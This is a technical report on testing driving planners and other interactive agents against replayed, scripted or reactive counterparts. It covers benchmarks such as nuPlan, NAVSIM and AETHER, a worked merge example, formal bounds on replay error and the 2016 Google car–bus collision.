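# Testing interactive agents against counterparts that cannot respond to them

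## Why tests use counterparts that cannot respond

Driverless cars, game-playing AIs, robots that share a task with a human, and customer service chatbots all work among people or other programs. How well such a system performs depends partly on what the others do, so its testers have to supply them. Live people cost money and may get hurt, so evaluators often use a stand-in, which can be a recording of what people once did, a script, or a simple rule. The system can't influence the stand-in, or can influence it in only one or two ways. Researchers in driving, cooperative games and dialogue have all built tests this way, and the choice of stand-in affects which mistakes a test can catch.

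*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) presents nuPlan, a widely used driving benchmark built from 1,282 hours of traffic recorded by human-driven cars with sensors in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. It offers both replayed and reactive traffic. In the replayed version, a simulator recreates a street scene from one moment of the recording and replaces the human driver of the recording car with a driving program. The program can steer and brake differently from the human, but all the other cars, cyclists and pedestrians repeat what they did in the recording. If the human waited for a van to pass and the program pulls out instead, the van still follows its recorded path at its recorded speed, and the simulator records a collision if the two meet.

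The driving program is the *agent under test*, the system whose performance the evaluator wants to measure. A *counterpart* is any other party in the test, such as the van here or a teammate, opponent or customer in other settings. In *log replay*, counterparts repeat recorded behaviour whatever the agent under test does. Driving researchers also call the vehicle under test the *ego vehicle* and the software that chooses its path the *planner*.

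### Open and closed loops

*Open-loop testing* scores an agent's outputs on recorded situations. A driving planner, for example, proposes a path for one moment of a recording, and the evaluator measures how far that path lies from the one the human drove. The next recorded moment is the same whatever the planner proposed. In *closed-loop testing*, the agent's actions determine the situations it meets next. If the planner drifts left, the simulated car drifts left, and the planner has to continue from there. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a driving simulator from the driverless-car company Waymo, distinguishes the two by feedback from the simulation, since an open-loop metric scores each time step without it.

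A test called "closed-loop" may be only partly interactive. Under log replay, the ego vehicle's actions change its own position but not the movement of other traffic. *nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021), the paper that first proposed the benchmark, therefore set three tasks: open-loop; non-reactive closed-loop, in which the other vehicles follow their logged paths; and reactive closed-loop, in which a model drives them.

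Conversation has the same structure. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of extended exchanges with language models, separate static from interactive evaluation. A static test consists of fixed pairs $(h_t, y_t)$, where $h_t$ is a dialogue history and $y_t$ the target that the evaluator compares with the model's answer. In an interactive test the user's next input $q_{t+1}$ depends on the history and on the model's latest reply $r_t$:

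$$q_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid h_t, r_t)$$

The history $h_t$ also contains the model's earlier replies. If neither those replies nor the latest reply $r_t$ affects the user's next message $q_{t+1}$, the user in the test is a counterpart that cannot respond, however natural its messages sound.

*TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark for chat assistants, has a conversational equivalent of each of the three driving tasks. One condition is open-loop testing: it gives the assistant a whole dialogue conducted by a different model and scores only the assistant's final answer. Another is log replay with sentences instead of trajectories. The assistant writes every reply itself, but the user's lines come from the other model's conversation. In the standard condition, a *user simulator*, a language model that plays the human user, writes each line in response to what the assistant has just said.

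### Counterparts in order of responsiveness

The following list runs from the least to the most responsive kind of counterpart, based on what the counterpart's next action can depend on.

- Replayed: the counterpart repeats a recording, like the van.
- Scripted: the counterpart follows a sequence that the evaluator wrote in advance. In one test in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), part of a European safety rating for new cars, a dummy car holds a constant speed ahead of the test vehicle and then brakes.
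- Scripted with branches: the script waits for conditions. ASAM's *Introduction* to OpenSCENARIO, a standard file format for simulated driving scenes, describes events that start when a condition becomes true, so a pedestrian could step off the kerb once the ego vehicle is 20 metres away.
- Rule-based reactive: a formula works out the next action from the present situation. The usual one in driving is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a simulated car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car ahead.
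- Learned reactive: a model that has learned from recorded behaviour chooses the next action. *nuPlan-R* (2025) puts models of this kind in place of nuPlan's IDM cars.
- Adaptive: the counterpart also changes its policy, meaning its whole way of choosing actions, as it learns how the agent behaves. *NestRL* (2026) pairs agents with teammates that adjust to them over repeated rounds.
- Trained against the agent: an opponent plays thousands of games against one frozen program and keeps whatever beats it.
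- Human: a person drives, plays or talks in real time.

Li and colleagues use "static" for a test with a fixed transcript, but in *NestRL* a "static" partner is one whose policy stays the same, and it may still respond to every move the agent makes. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), for example, uses what it calls a fixed partner, a model that learned to imitate recorded human players but picks each action according to the state of the game. In this report, a *reactive counterpart* is one whose next action depends on what the agent under test has just done, and an *adaptive counterpart* is one that also changes its policy. The imitation model is reactive but not adaptive, and the van is neither.

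A counterpart's place in the list also doesn't guarantee that it behaves well. A learned model can produce very lifelike traffic as long as everyone drives as they did in the recording, but still react badly once the ego vehicle does something else. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tests simulated traffic for this weakness. For some purposes, a vehicle that follows a crude rule but brakes in time may be a better counterpart.

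Responsiveness is also a matter of degree. In the version of the IDM car that Fu and colleagues supply with Waymax, the car keeps to the path that the original car took in the recording, and the formula adjusts only its speed, according to the distance and relative speed of the object directly in front. If the ego vehicle is that object and slows down, the IDM car brakes. If the ego vehicle is alongside and creeping over the lane marking, the IDM car carries on until the ego vehicle counts as being in front of it. It can't swerve or change lanes to make room, and it doesn't respond to an indicator light or a hesitant start at a junction. In nuPlan's reactive mode, only the vehicles follow the formula, so a planner may encounter both responsive cars and unresponsive cyclists in the same test. Pedestrians and cyclists still replay the recording, because Karnchanachari and colleagues judged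 their behaviour "often uncooperative and thus hard to model".

Saying that a test has "reactive agents" isn't very informative. The evaluator needs to know which of the tested agent's actions change the counterpart's behaviour, and whether those include the actions the test is supposed to judge.

### Why evaluators choose them anyway

There are solid reasons to use the tests near the top of the list, so the list isn't a ranking from bad tests to good ones. However, these reasons don't all support the same choice of test.

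The most obvious reason to use counterparts that cannot respond is cost. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), a study of agents that team up with strangers in a game, recruited players online and paid each of them $7, plus a bonus of up to $3, for a session of about 30 minutes. Each session contained three four-minute rounds, so an hour of actual play cost $35 to $50. That is affordable for a final check, but too expensive for a developer who wants to compare hundreds of versions of an agent over thousands of games. People also learn and get tired, so the same person may play differently with the tenth agent than with the first. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) reports that the field usually substitutes synthetic partners for people, but that researchers have rarely checked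 directly whether rankings obtained with them hold for real people.

Safety matters most in driving tests. Fu and colleagues give the cost and risk of real-world driving as the reason for simulation. Evaluators can stage a near-collision on a test track, but putting a volunteer in the other car would be too dangerous. In *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues describe mannequins and a mock vehicle that look real to radar, lidar and cameras, and that a car can hit without damage to itself or to them. Even so, Euro NCAP leaves every head-on scenario out of its laboratories' regular verification tests, citing the limits of the moving platforms and the risk to staff and equipment. A manufacturer that claims its car can handle a head-on scenario has to supply evidence from simulation or from its own track.

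Cost and safety are both reasons not to test with people, but safety doesn't explain why an evaluator would choose a recording over a reactive simulation, since neither endangers anyone. Cost is part of the reason, because someone has to build the reactive model and show that it behaves sensibly, whereas a recording is ready to play. The stronger reason is that a recording gives the evaluator more control.

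Evaluators want a test to give the same result when repeated and to be the same for every agent. Public roads are the worst place for this, and *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) ranks them below closed courses and simulators for controllability. Scripts are the best way to meet both aims. The stated main purpose of OpenSCENARIO is to describe "predictable, highly precise scenarios", and Euro NCAP requires comparable precision from physical machinery. A Euro NCAP run counts only if the dummy car stays within 1 km/h of its set speed and 10 centimetres of its set path until the test car's warning or automatic brakes come on. A reactive simulation can also be repeatable if it contains no randomness, but it will not give two different planners the same traffic, because the surrounding cars move differently around a planner that brakes early than around a bolder one.

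In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) criticize the use of log replay in training and train their driving model among reactive vehicles instead. They still test it on log replay because, they argue, a score from reactive traffic would reflect both the quality of the ego vehicle's driving and the accuracy of the model that controls the other vehicles.

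The argument is fair, since a poor traffic model could spoil a comparison. But replayed traffic also influences the score, because replay assumes that nobody reacts to the ego vehicle, and that assumption suits some planners better than others. Identical inputs can also produce different tests for a simpler reason. Schnelle and colleagues, who put Waymo's driverless car through track tests designed for driver-assistance systems, point out that a car that slows early may never enter the conflict the script prepared for it.

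The last reason is realism. A recording captures real human behaviour, including odd pauses and small discourtesies that no formula would generate, and replay recreates the scene almost perfectly for a planner that stays close to the recorded route. This is probably the best thing about replay. But the people in the recording were responding to each other and to the human driving the recording car. The further the agent under test departs from what that driver did, the less reason there is to think that those people would have behaved the same way.

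UN News (2026) reports that new UN rules for automated driving require manufacturers to ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria.

### Three errors

Unresponsive counterparts can push a score up or down. Two of the errors below flatter the agent, and the third counts against it.

*Assumed deference* is the failure in which an agent relies on others giving way and acts safely or well only if they do. For example, a planner may turn across oncoming traffic into a gap that is long enough only if the approaching driver brakes. If the simulated driver always brakes, the turn looks competent. Replay would expose this turn, since a recorded car doesn't brake for the planner, but it can hide the same failure elsewhere. If a driver in the recording slowed to let the human merge, the recorded car will slow for any planner, even one that did nothing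 to create the gap. Yadav and Meisen object to replay in training partly because the ego vehicle can wait passively for a guaranteed gap and never has to negotiate one.

*Exploitation of yielding* is the failure in which an agent scores well by taking advantage of counterparts that always give way. Driving scores usually reward progress, so a planner can score well by pushing into every queue if the other cars always brake. A bargaining program could do the same by repeatedly refusing a scripted seller who drops the price each time. This failure differs from assumed deference because the agent's good score depends on the yielding. An agent that assumes deference might rely on other drivers to brake at a single junction and gain almost nothing from it.

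A *false failure* is a test failure that a responsive counterpart would have prevented. *AETHER* (2026), a testbed for driving software, illustrates the standard case. The ego vehicle slows down where the human driver had not, and the replayed car behind runs into it, whereas a reactive car would brake. Caesar and colleagues described this problem when they wrote of replayed vehicles "naively colliding with the ego vehicle". Similarly, in a replayed conversation, a model might sensibly ask which of two orders the customer means and receive a line from another conversation, such as thanks for a refund the model never gave.

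Some false failures are obvious, such as when a replayed car drives into a stationary vehicle in clear view. Others require a judgement about how a person would have reacted. If the ego vehicle brakes hard for no reason and a replayed car hits it from behind, an alert driver might have stopped in time and a distracted one might not. Rerunning the scene with a reactive follower gives only one model's prediction of what would have happened.

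## What a replayed test measures, and what it gets wrong

People usually treat a log-replay score as an estimate of how well the agent would do among real people. Defining both quantities makes it easier to see when that is justified.

Let $\pi$ be the policy of the agent under test and $\sigma$ the policy of the counterpart, or of all the counterparts together. At each time step $t$ both observe the shared history $h_t$, a list of everything that either has done so far. The agent then chooses an action $a_t$ and the counterpart an action $b_t$. After $T$ steps, a reward function $R$ scores the whole episode. The evaluator wants the expected reward when each side responds to the other:

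$$J(\pi,\sigma)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(a_{1:T},\,b_{1:T})\big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h_t),\quad b_t\sim\sigma(\cdot\mid h_t)$$

Log replay puts in place of $b_t$ the action $\bar b_t$ that the counterpart took on the day of the recording, when an earlier agent $\pi_0$ was in control (in nuPlan, a human driver):

$$\hat J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(a_{1:T},\,\bar b_{1:T})\big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)$$

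The agent still responds to the counterpart, but $\sigma$ has dropped out of the formula, and the counterpart's actions are all responses to $\pi_0$.

Replay does no harm if $\pi$ repeats every recorded action. The history at each step is then the recorded history, so each $\bar b_t$ is a response to it, and the replayed episode has the same return as the recorded one. If $\pi$ first departs from the recording at step $t^*$, the counterpart's action at $t^*$ is still valid, because the counterpart chooses it before seeing the departure. From the next step on, each recorded action is a response to something that didn't happen. Replay can give the wrong score even to the human driver who made the recording. If the same driver came back and pulled away half a second later, the recorded traffic would still be reacting to the first attempt.

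The size of the error depends on how differently the counterpart would have behaved. Let $\delta_t$ measure this at step $t$, as the largest gap between the probabilities that $\sigma$ gives to any set of actions after the replayed history and after the recorded one. It is 0 if the counterpart would behave identically and 1 if its behaviour would have nothing in common. Averaged over many recordings, the error has a ceiling:

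$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\hat J(\pi)]-J(\pi,\sigma)\,\big|\;\le\;(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t>t^*}\delta_t\Big]$$

A replayed episode and a real one can stay identical until the counterpart does something that isn't in the recording. The chance of that at step $t$ is $\delta_t$, so the chance that it ever happens is at most the sum of $\delta_t$ over all steps. When it does happen, the score can change by at most the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards.

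The ceiling rises with every step after the departure. At ten steps per second, a four-second test has 40 steps and a fifteen-second test has 150, so a $\delta_t$ of 0.002 at each step adds up to 0.08 in the shorter test and 0.3 in the longer one. The ceiling also depends on how sensitive the counterpart is to the agent's behaviour, and not directly on how far the agent strays. On an empty road, an ego vehicle can drive much faster than the human did without changing anyone's behaviour, while a 20-centimetre drift over a lane marking may make a nearby driver brake.

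### Two older versions of the problem

Designers of recommendation systems have a similar difficulty. They want to know how a new policy for choosing recommendations would perform, but their records show only how customers responded to the old policy's choices. *contextual* (2018), which describes a software package for testing such policies, calls this partial feedback. Estimating one policy's value from data collected under another is known as *off-policy evaluation*, and *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes it as a step before live testing.

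The standard method is to reweight the recorded episodes. *Advances and Challenges in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2021) gives the formula, which in the notation used here is

$$J(\pi,\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_0}\big[w(\tau)\,R(\tau)\big],\qquad w(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid h_t)}$$

where $\tau$ is a recorded episode. Episodes in which the old agent happened to act as the new one would have acted count for more. The counterpart's probabilities appear in both the top and the bottom of the fraction and cancel, so the evaluator needs no model of $\sigma$. This is nearly the reverse of log replay. Reweighting keeps each episode whole, so every reaction in the data is a reaction to what the agent really did, whereas log replay changes the agent's half of the episode and keeps the other half.

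*Advances and Challenges in Conversational Recommender Systems* warns that the estimate becomes very noisy when the new policy differs a lot from the old one. A driving planner that makes 150 choices in a row will match almost no recorded drive. If no recorded human ever pulled out in front of a driver who wasn't slowing down, no weighting can show what would have happened.

Robert Lucas described a related problem in economics in 1976. Forecasters were using estimates of how people had responded to past economic policy to predict the effects of new policies, and Lucas objected that people would change their behaviour once the policy changed. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) explains that people notice when policy departs systematically from its usual pattern, revise their beliefs about what the policymaker will do next, and adjust, so responses estimated from past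 data no longer hold. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) links the critique to off-policy evaluation. It describes a method that infers the hidden chance factors behind a recorded episode, then uses a causal model to rerun the episode under the new policy. The result is unbiased if the causal model is correct, and the survey adds that Lucas's critique applies most strongly when the agent's own policy helps to generate the data. Log replay amounts to using this method with a causal model in which the agent's actions affect no one else.

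The parallel isn't perfect, because Lucas was concerned with people who learn that the rules have changed, which makes them adaptive counterparts in this report's terms. A replayed driver fails to do something simpler. A real driver would have seen the car pull out and braked, without learning anything about its policy. Lucas's argument also applies to $J(\pi,\sigma)$ itself, which treats $\sigma$ as fixed. If driverless cars become common and always give way, people may start to drive differently around them.

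Other drivers will usually notice a small departure from past driving at once, so it is harmless only if it makes no difference to them. Some economists defend small departures from past policy on the ground that the public would take a long time to notice them, but that defence doesn't carry over to traffic.

### A merge with three policies

Suppose a car has to join a road as another driver approaches. Going first scores 1 point, waiting until the driver has passed scores 0.6, and a crash loses 10. An "always go" policy pulls out whatever the driver does, and an "always wait" policy never goes first. A third policy edges out, watches the other car and goes only if the driver yields. Edging out takes a little time, so this policy scores 0.95 if the driver yields and 0.55 if not.

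| Policy | Replay of a log where the driver yielded | Replay of a log where the driver did not yield | Average if 90% of drivers yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go | 1 | −10 | −0.1 |
| Always wait | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Edge out | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

On a log where the driver yielded, "always go" wins. Among real drivers who yield 90% of the time, the same policy is the worst of the three, because $0.9\times1+0.1\times(-10)=-0.1$. If $p$ is the share of drivers who yield, "always go" earns $p-10(1-p)=11p-10$, so it beats waiting only when

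$$11p-10>0.6,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\tfrac{10.6}{11}\approx 96.4\%$$

Edging out earns $0.55+0.4p$, which makes it the best policy when between 12.5% and about 99.5% of drivers yield. Waiting is better below that range, and "always go" is better above it. Yet edging out doesn't rank first on either log. On the log where the driver kept going, waiting scores best and edging out is slightly behind.

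More recordings would help, but at a real merge a driver's decision to yield usually depends on what the merging car does. If it didn't, an evaluator with 90 logs of the first kind and 10 of the second would get the last column of the table exactly right.

Suppose the humans in the recordings all stopped at the line and waited, and 10% of drivers let them in. Replay then gives edging out an average score of 0.59, just below the 0.6 for waiting. If edging out would have persuaded 90% of drivers to yield, its true value is 0.91. Replay doesn't count the agent's influence on other drivers, and recording another thousand merges of the same kind wouldn't change the result.

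The error can also go the other way. Suppose instead that the recorded humans edged out and 90% of drivers yielded. Replay scores "always go" at −0.1. If the sudden move leaves only 80% of drivers able to brake in time, the true score is −1.2. If 98% slam on the brakes because they have no choice, the true score is 0.78, which is better than waiting. The evaluator can't determine from the recordings which score is right.

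### The same episodes with replayed and reactive traffic

*AETHER*, from Tongji University, directly compares tests that use replayed traffic with tests that use reactive traffic. It turns recorded drives into 3D scenes that a simulator can render from new positions, so a planner that relies on camera images still gets plausible ones after leaving the recorded path. Four planners each drove 55 scenes from three starting states, the recorded one and two slightly shifted ones. They drove each episode, which lasted up to 12 seconds, once with replayed traffic and once with reactive traffic. After four technical failures, 656 pairs of runs remained.

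In the reactive version, each car follows its recorded path and speed until the ego vehicle or another car blocks its way. A formula from the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) then makes it brake, and afterwards it catches up with its recorded schedule. The developers counted a collision as the planner's fault unless the ego vehicle was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind.

| Planner | At fault, replayed | At fault, reactive | Not at fault, replayed | Not at fault, reactive |
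|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 28 | 32 | 50 | 1 |
| UniAD | 26 | 29 | 52 | 0 |
| GaussianFusion | 24 | 32 | 58 | 8 |
| VAD | 35 | 46 | 35 | 0 |
| All | 113 | 139 | 195 | 9 |

Collisions that weren't the planner's fault fell from 195 to 9 once the traffic could react. Under replay, 98% of them were rear-end collisions. Sharp braking by the planner could explain few of these, since the developers found that the ego vehicle had braked harder than 4 m/s² in the preceding two seconds in only 6% of cases. The rear-end collisions were false failures, and they affected nearly 30% of the episodes.

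The evidence on the planners' own mistakes is much weaker. According to the abstract, replay under-counts the collisions that the ego vehicle causes. That may be true, but the experiment doesn't establish it. At-fault collisions rose from 113 to 139 with reactive traffic, or from 17% to 21% of episodes, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference, −2 to +10 percentage points, includes zero. The count rose for all four planners, though each planner's interval also includes zero.

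Two features of the set-up could produce such a rise. An episode ends at a collision, so a planner hit by a replayed car three seconds in has no chance to cause a crash later, and replay would under-count the crashes it causes. However, the reactive version also adds as many as six cars where traffic is thin, so the two conditions differ in the amount of traffic as well as in its behaviour. Some of the crashes may also be due to poor images, though by the developers' measure of image quality, 64% of the at-fault collisions in reactive traffic happened while the rendered view was still reliable.

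The four planners ranked in the same order in both conditions, although the data can't separate planners with adjacent ranks. This may reassure anyone who uses replay only to compare planners. However, a planner doesn't lose the collision part of its score for collisions that aren't its fault, so the scoring had already removed most of the error that replay introduced.

Results with the reactive traffic can't be treated as ground truth either, because the cars can't change lanes and the developers did not test whether they behave like real drivers. In one check, they replaced their traffic with three plain IDM cars on a subset of 20 scenes. This changed whether the episode ended in a collision in 52% of UniAD's episodes and 45% of TransFuser's, and UniAD's score rose from 0.44 to 0.59. The swap changed both the number of cars and their behaviour, so the two effects can't be separated, but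 it shows that two tests with "reactive traffic" can give very different results.

The recorded pedestrians repeated their movements in both conditions. The developers tested their own pedestrian model separately. Its pedestrians stepped out earlier in 92% of the cases where the ego vehicle slowed to let them cross, which scripted pedestrians never did. But collision rates were similar, at 16% with scripted pedestrians and 20% with modelled ones, when the developers timed pedestrians to enter the lane between half a second and six seconds before the ego vehicle arrived. In that test the vehicle has to avoid someone who is already in its way, so that person's response probably matters less. Scripts and recordings are likely to mislead most when the two parties still have to settle who goes first.

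### Deciding who was at fault

The simplest repair is to leave replay as it is and stop counting collisions that happen only because the replayed vehicles cannot react. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper on a popular benchmark built from nuPlan's recordings, does this, and *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact rule. The planner is at fault if its vehicle hits something stationary, hits anything with its front, or is hit on the side while in a junction or across more than one lane.

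The rule removes the typical rear-end collision, but not every false failure. For example, a pedestrian may have crossed just behind the human driver's car. If the planner drives a little more slowly, the replayed pedestrian walks in front of it, and under the rule a frontal collision is always the planner's fault.

The greater danger is that the rule excuses real mistakes. In the merge example, suppose "always go" pulls fully into its lane and the driver who didn't yield hits it from behind. Under the rule, the planner is not at fault. If the evaluator then ignores the crash, "always go" scores 1 on both kinds of log and comes first on each. The rule was meant to remove false failures, but here it also hides the planner's assumption that other drivers will yield. To judge the case properly, the evaluator would have to check whether the other driver had time to stop, which the point of contact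 alone doesn't show.

At-fault rules can also give little credit for a useful skill, such as checking for traffic behind before changing lanes. On NAVSIM's main test set, a planner that sees only through forward-facing cameras scored 83.8 out of 100. Planners with cameras all round scored 83.4 and 84.0, and one that adds lidar to the forward cameras also scored 84.0. *NAVSIM* suggests that the fault rule partly explains why the scores are so close, since a planner loses little by ignoring what is behind it.

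### Shorter plans and second starts

NAVSIM also limits the error by keeping episodes short. The planner sees real camera images from one moment and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then drives the ego vehicle along that path while the other road users replay the recording. The score is

$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

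where NC stands for no at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision, and C for comfort. A planner that causes a collision with another road user or leaves the road scores zero for the scene.

With a short horizon, there are fewer steps over which the recording can become wrong. Even in four seconds, though, a car at 50 km/h covers about 55 metres, and most drivers would have reacted to a merging vehicle well before the end. The planner also gets no feedback after it commits to a plan. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that the benchmark is "best viewed as open-loop evaluation with simulation-based metrics". *S2Planner* (2026), which uses the benchmark, cautions that the score doesn't measure long-horizon behaviour among agents that react.

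This rules out the best policy in the merge example, which is to edge out and go if the driver yields. A path fixed in advance can't depend on what the driver does, so the planner has to submit either a plan to go or a plan to wait.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, try to recover some of what a single plan misses. Their method, released as NAVSIM v2, has two stages. In the first, the planner commits to a four-second path from a real image, as before, but the surrounding cars now follow the IDM. For the second stage, the evaluators have already rendered images from a set of places where the vehicle might have ended up. These lie around the spot that the human reached after four seconds, every half metre to the side up to two metres, and every five metres forwards and back within the range that a car could physically reach. The planner makes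 a new plan from each of these images, and the evaluators score them all. The final score is

$$s=s_1\sum_i \hat w_i\,s_2^{(i)},\qquad \hat w_i\propto\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x_i-\hat x\rVert^2}{2\sigma_w^2}\Big)$$

where $s_1$ is the first-stage score, $s_2^{(i)}$ the score from starting point $x_i$, and $\hat x$ the place where the planner's first path ended. $\sigma_w$ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance, so starting points close to $\hat x$ count most. A scene needs about 13 calls to the planner, against 80 for an eight-second closed-loop run.

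The second stage exposes weaknesses that a test starting from the human's position can't. One planner scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on rendered images of the same views, so rendering had little effect on its score. From the shifted positions, it scored 44.2. Many planners apparently drive well only when they are close to where a human would have been.

Pseudo-simulation still has gaps as a test of interaction. The planner can replan only once, at four seconds, and can't respond to anything between plans. The second-stage scenes also exist before the test begins, so the planner's behaviour affects only their weights. Two planners that finish the first stage in the same place get nearly the same second stage, even if one cut off another driver to get there, and any annoyance or caution this would have caused in that driver is lost. The method also replaces replayed counterparts, which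 never yield, with IDM cars that nearly always yield because they brake for whatever is in front of them.

### What the closed-loop reference measures

Both benchmarks use a correlation with closed-loop driving as evidence that their shortcuts are sound. Cao and colleagues scored 83 planners, 37 rule-based and 46 learned, in both pseudo-simulation and nuPlan's simulator. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.89, so one accounts for about 80% of the variation in the other ($R^2=0.8$). Single-stage scoring reached an $R^2$ of 0.7. The strength of this evidence depends on the traffic in the simulator used as the reference.

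*NAVSIM* compares the original benchmark's scores for 151 planners with nuPlan's 15-second closed-loop scores, which also use replayed background traffic unless stated otherwise. The comparison shows that four seconds of replay predict fifteen seconds of replay in which the planner can update its plan. When the researchers replaced the replayed traffic with IDM cars, the correlation hardly changed, and they suggest that the two kinds of traffic may be about equally difficult. Another possible reason is that neither score penalizes a planner for being hit from behind. *AETHER* measured its largest effect on those collisions, so comparing two scores that ignore them would not detect it.

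For pseudo-simulation, Cao and colleagues compare their method with "standard reactive closed-loop evaluation" but don't say which of nuPlan's two traffic modes produced the reference scores. The wording suggests the IDM mode. If so, the test and the reference share a model of how other drivers behave, which may explain some of their agreement. If the reference used replay instead, its scores would contain the errors that the new method is meant to reduce. Either way, an $R^2$ of 0.8 measures how well one simulation predicts another. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown a correlation with real driving and list the simple background traffic among the method's limitations. *nuPlan-R* offers a different reference, with learned traffic that its developers found more realistic than the IDM cars. Learned traffic needs its own checks, however, such as those in *ReactSim-Bench*.

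The wide spread of ability among the 83 planners also raises the correlation. They include programs that simply hold a constant speed and some of the best planners available for nuPlan, and almost any sensible test will separate those. A developer usually has to choose between two good planners that differ in how they handle other people, and a high correlation across all 83 is weak evidence that the test can rank that pair correctly.

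## Assumed deference: counting on others to give way

A driving planner has to choose a path before it knows what the people around it will do. Most planners generate candidate paths, predict where nearby road users will be over the next few seconds, score each path for risk, delay and discomfort, and pick the one with the best score. If the planner predicts that an approaching driver will slow down, a path crossing in front of that car looks clear, and the score doesn't show that the path is clear only if the driver does slow down.

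A modest error in the prediction can cause trouble. In the merge example, pulling out regardless beat waiting only if more than 96.4% of drivers yielded. A planner that estimates 99% when the true figure is 90% will pull out when it should wait, yet nine times out of ten the other driver will brake and the merge will look skilful. The planner also recalculates several times a second, so an early mistake need not end in a crash. Assumed deference does harm when the planner overestimates the chance that others will yield and is also too slow to correct its estimate.

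### The Google car and the bus

On 14 February 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars was preparing to turn right from El Camino Real in Mountain View, California. The right-hand lane was wide enough for two lines of traffic. According to Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), originally Google's monthly report on the project, Google had started only several weeks earlier to make its cars hug the right-hand edge of such lanes, as human drivers do, so that others could pass on the left. Sandbags around a storm drain blocked the car's path. It stopped, let some vehicles go by, and began to angle back towards the middle of the lane.

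A Google self-driving car touched the side of a city bus that both its software and its test driver had expected to yield. *Google Self-Driving Car Caused its First Accident* (Crowe, 2016) quotes the accident report that Google filed with the California Department of Motor Vehicles. The software had detected the bus approaching from behind and predicted that it would yield because the car was ahead of it. Contact came about three seconds after the test driver saw the bus in the mirror, with the car moving at less than 2 mph and the bus at about 15 mph. No one was injured. *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street* (Pritchard, 2016) reports that the project's head, Chris Urmson, told the Associated Press, "We thought the bus was going to slow down."

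In those three seconds the bus covered about 20 metres and the car less than three metres. At 2 mph a car can stop within about 20 centimetres, even with gentle braking, so the car could still have stopped in time until shortly before contact. The test driver could have stopped it too, but had also assumed that the bus would give way.

Google's engineers reviewed the incident and thousands of variations on it in their simulator. They then changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield than other traffic.

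None of this shows that a flawed test caused the crash, but we can work out which kinds of test could have revealed the assumption. A month earlier, Google (2016) had described rerunning its entire driving history, more than two million miles, to check a change in how its cars turned left. If such a rerun used log replay, it could have exposed the problem, provided that some recording had a vehicle passing at the right moment. Probably few recordings did, because Google's cars had spent most of those miles in the middle of the lane, which left other traffic no room to pass within the lane.

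A simulated bus that brakes for anything in front of it would have let the car in and hidden the problem. Supervised driving on real roads was also a weak check. Fortune (2016) reported that when a test driver took control, Google replayed the situation in its simulator to see what would have happened otherwise, but a driver who expects the bus to stop has no reason to take control. The most direct test would have been a scene in which the bus keeps going at 15 mph, which was possible because Google's simulator could create new scenes as well as rerun old ones.

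### Where the overconfidence comes from

Prediction models learn from recordings of how people reacted to the drivers around them. Suppose those drivers signalled, crept forward and waited for a sign of cooperation before they merged. The recordings will contain a lot of yielding, and a model trained on them may predict just as much yielding for a planner that does none of those things. Average accuracy can also hide errors about small groups that behave differently. If buses make up 2% of the traffic, a model that treats all vehicles alike can be badly wrong about every bus and still look accurate overall.

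Some models also take the planner's own intended path as an input. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021) developed models that take a candidate path from the planner and return a distribution over what other road users will do given that path. This is sensible because people do react to what a car does, but a model that learns the relationship from recordings can reverse cause and effect.

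In a hypothetical set of 100 recorded merges, the driver on the main road eases off early in 60, and the merging human, seeing this, goes first in 57 of those. In the other 40 the driver holds speed, and the human goes first in only 3. So the human goes first in 60 merges, and the other driver yielded in 57 of them, or 95%. A model trained on these recordings will predict a 95% chance of yielding when the merging car goes first. But if a planner goes first every time, only 60% of drivers will yield, unless going first causes some of the others to yield. The humans usually went first because the other driver had yielded, but the model's prediction makes the yielding look like a result of going first.

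The notation of the previous section makes the error exact. Let $\sigma$ again be the other driver's policy and $\pi_0$ the policy of the human who was driving in the recordings. The two predictions are

$$p(b_{1:T}\mid a_{1:T})\;\propto\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}\sigma(b_t\mid h_t)\,\pi_0(a_t\mid h_t)$$

$$p\big(b_{1:T}\mid do(a_{1:T})\big)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\sigma(b_t\mid h_t)$$

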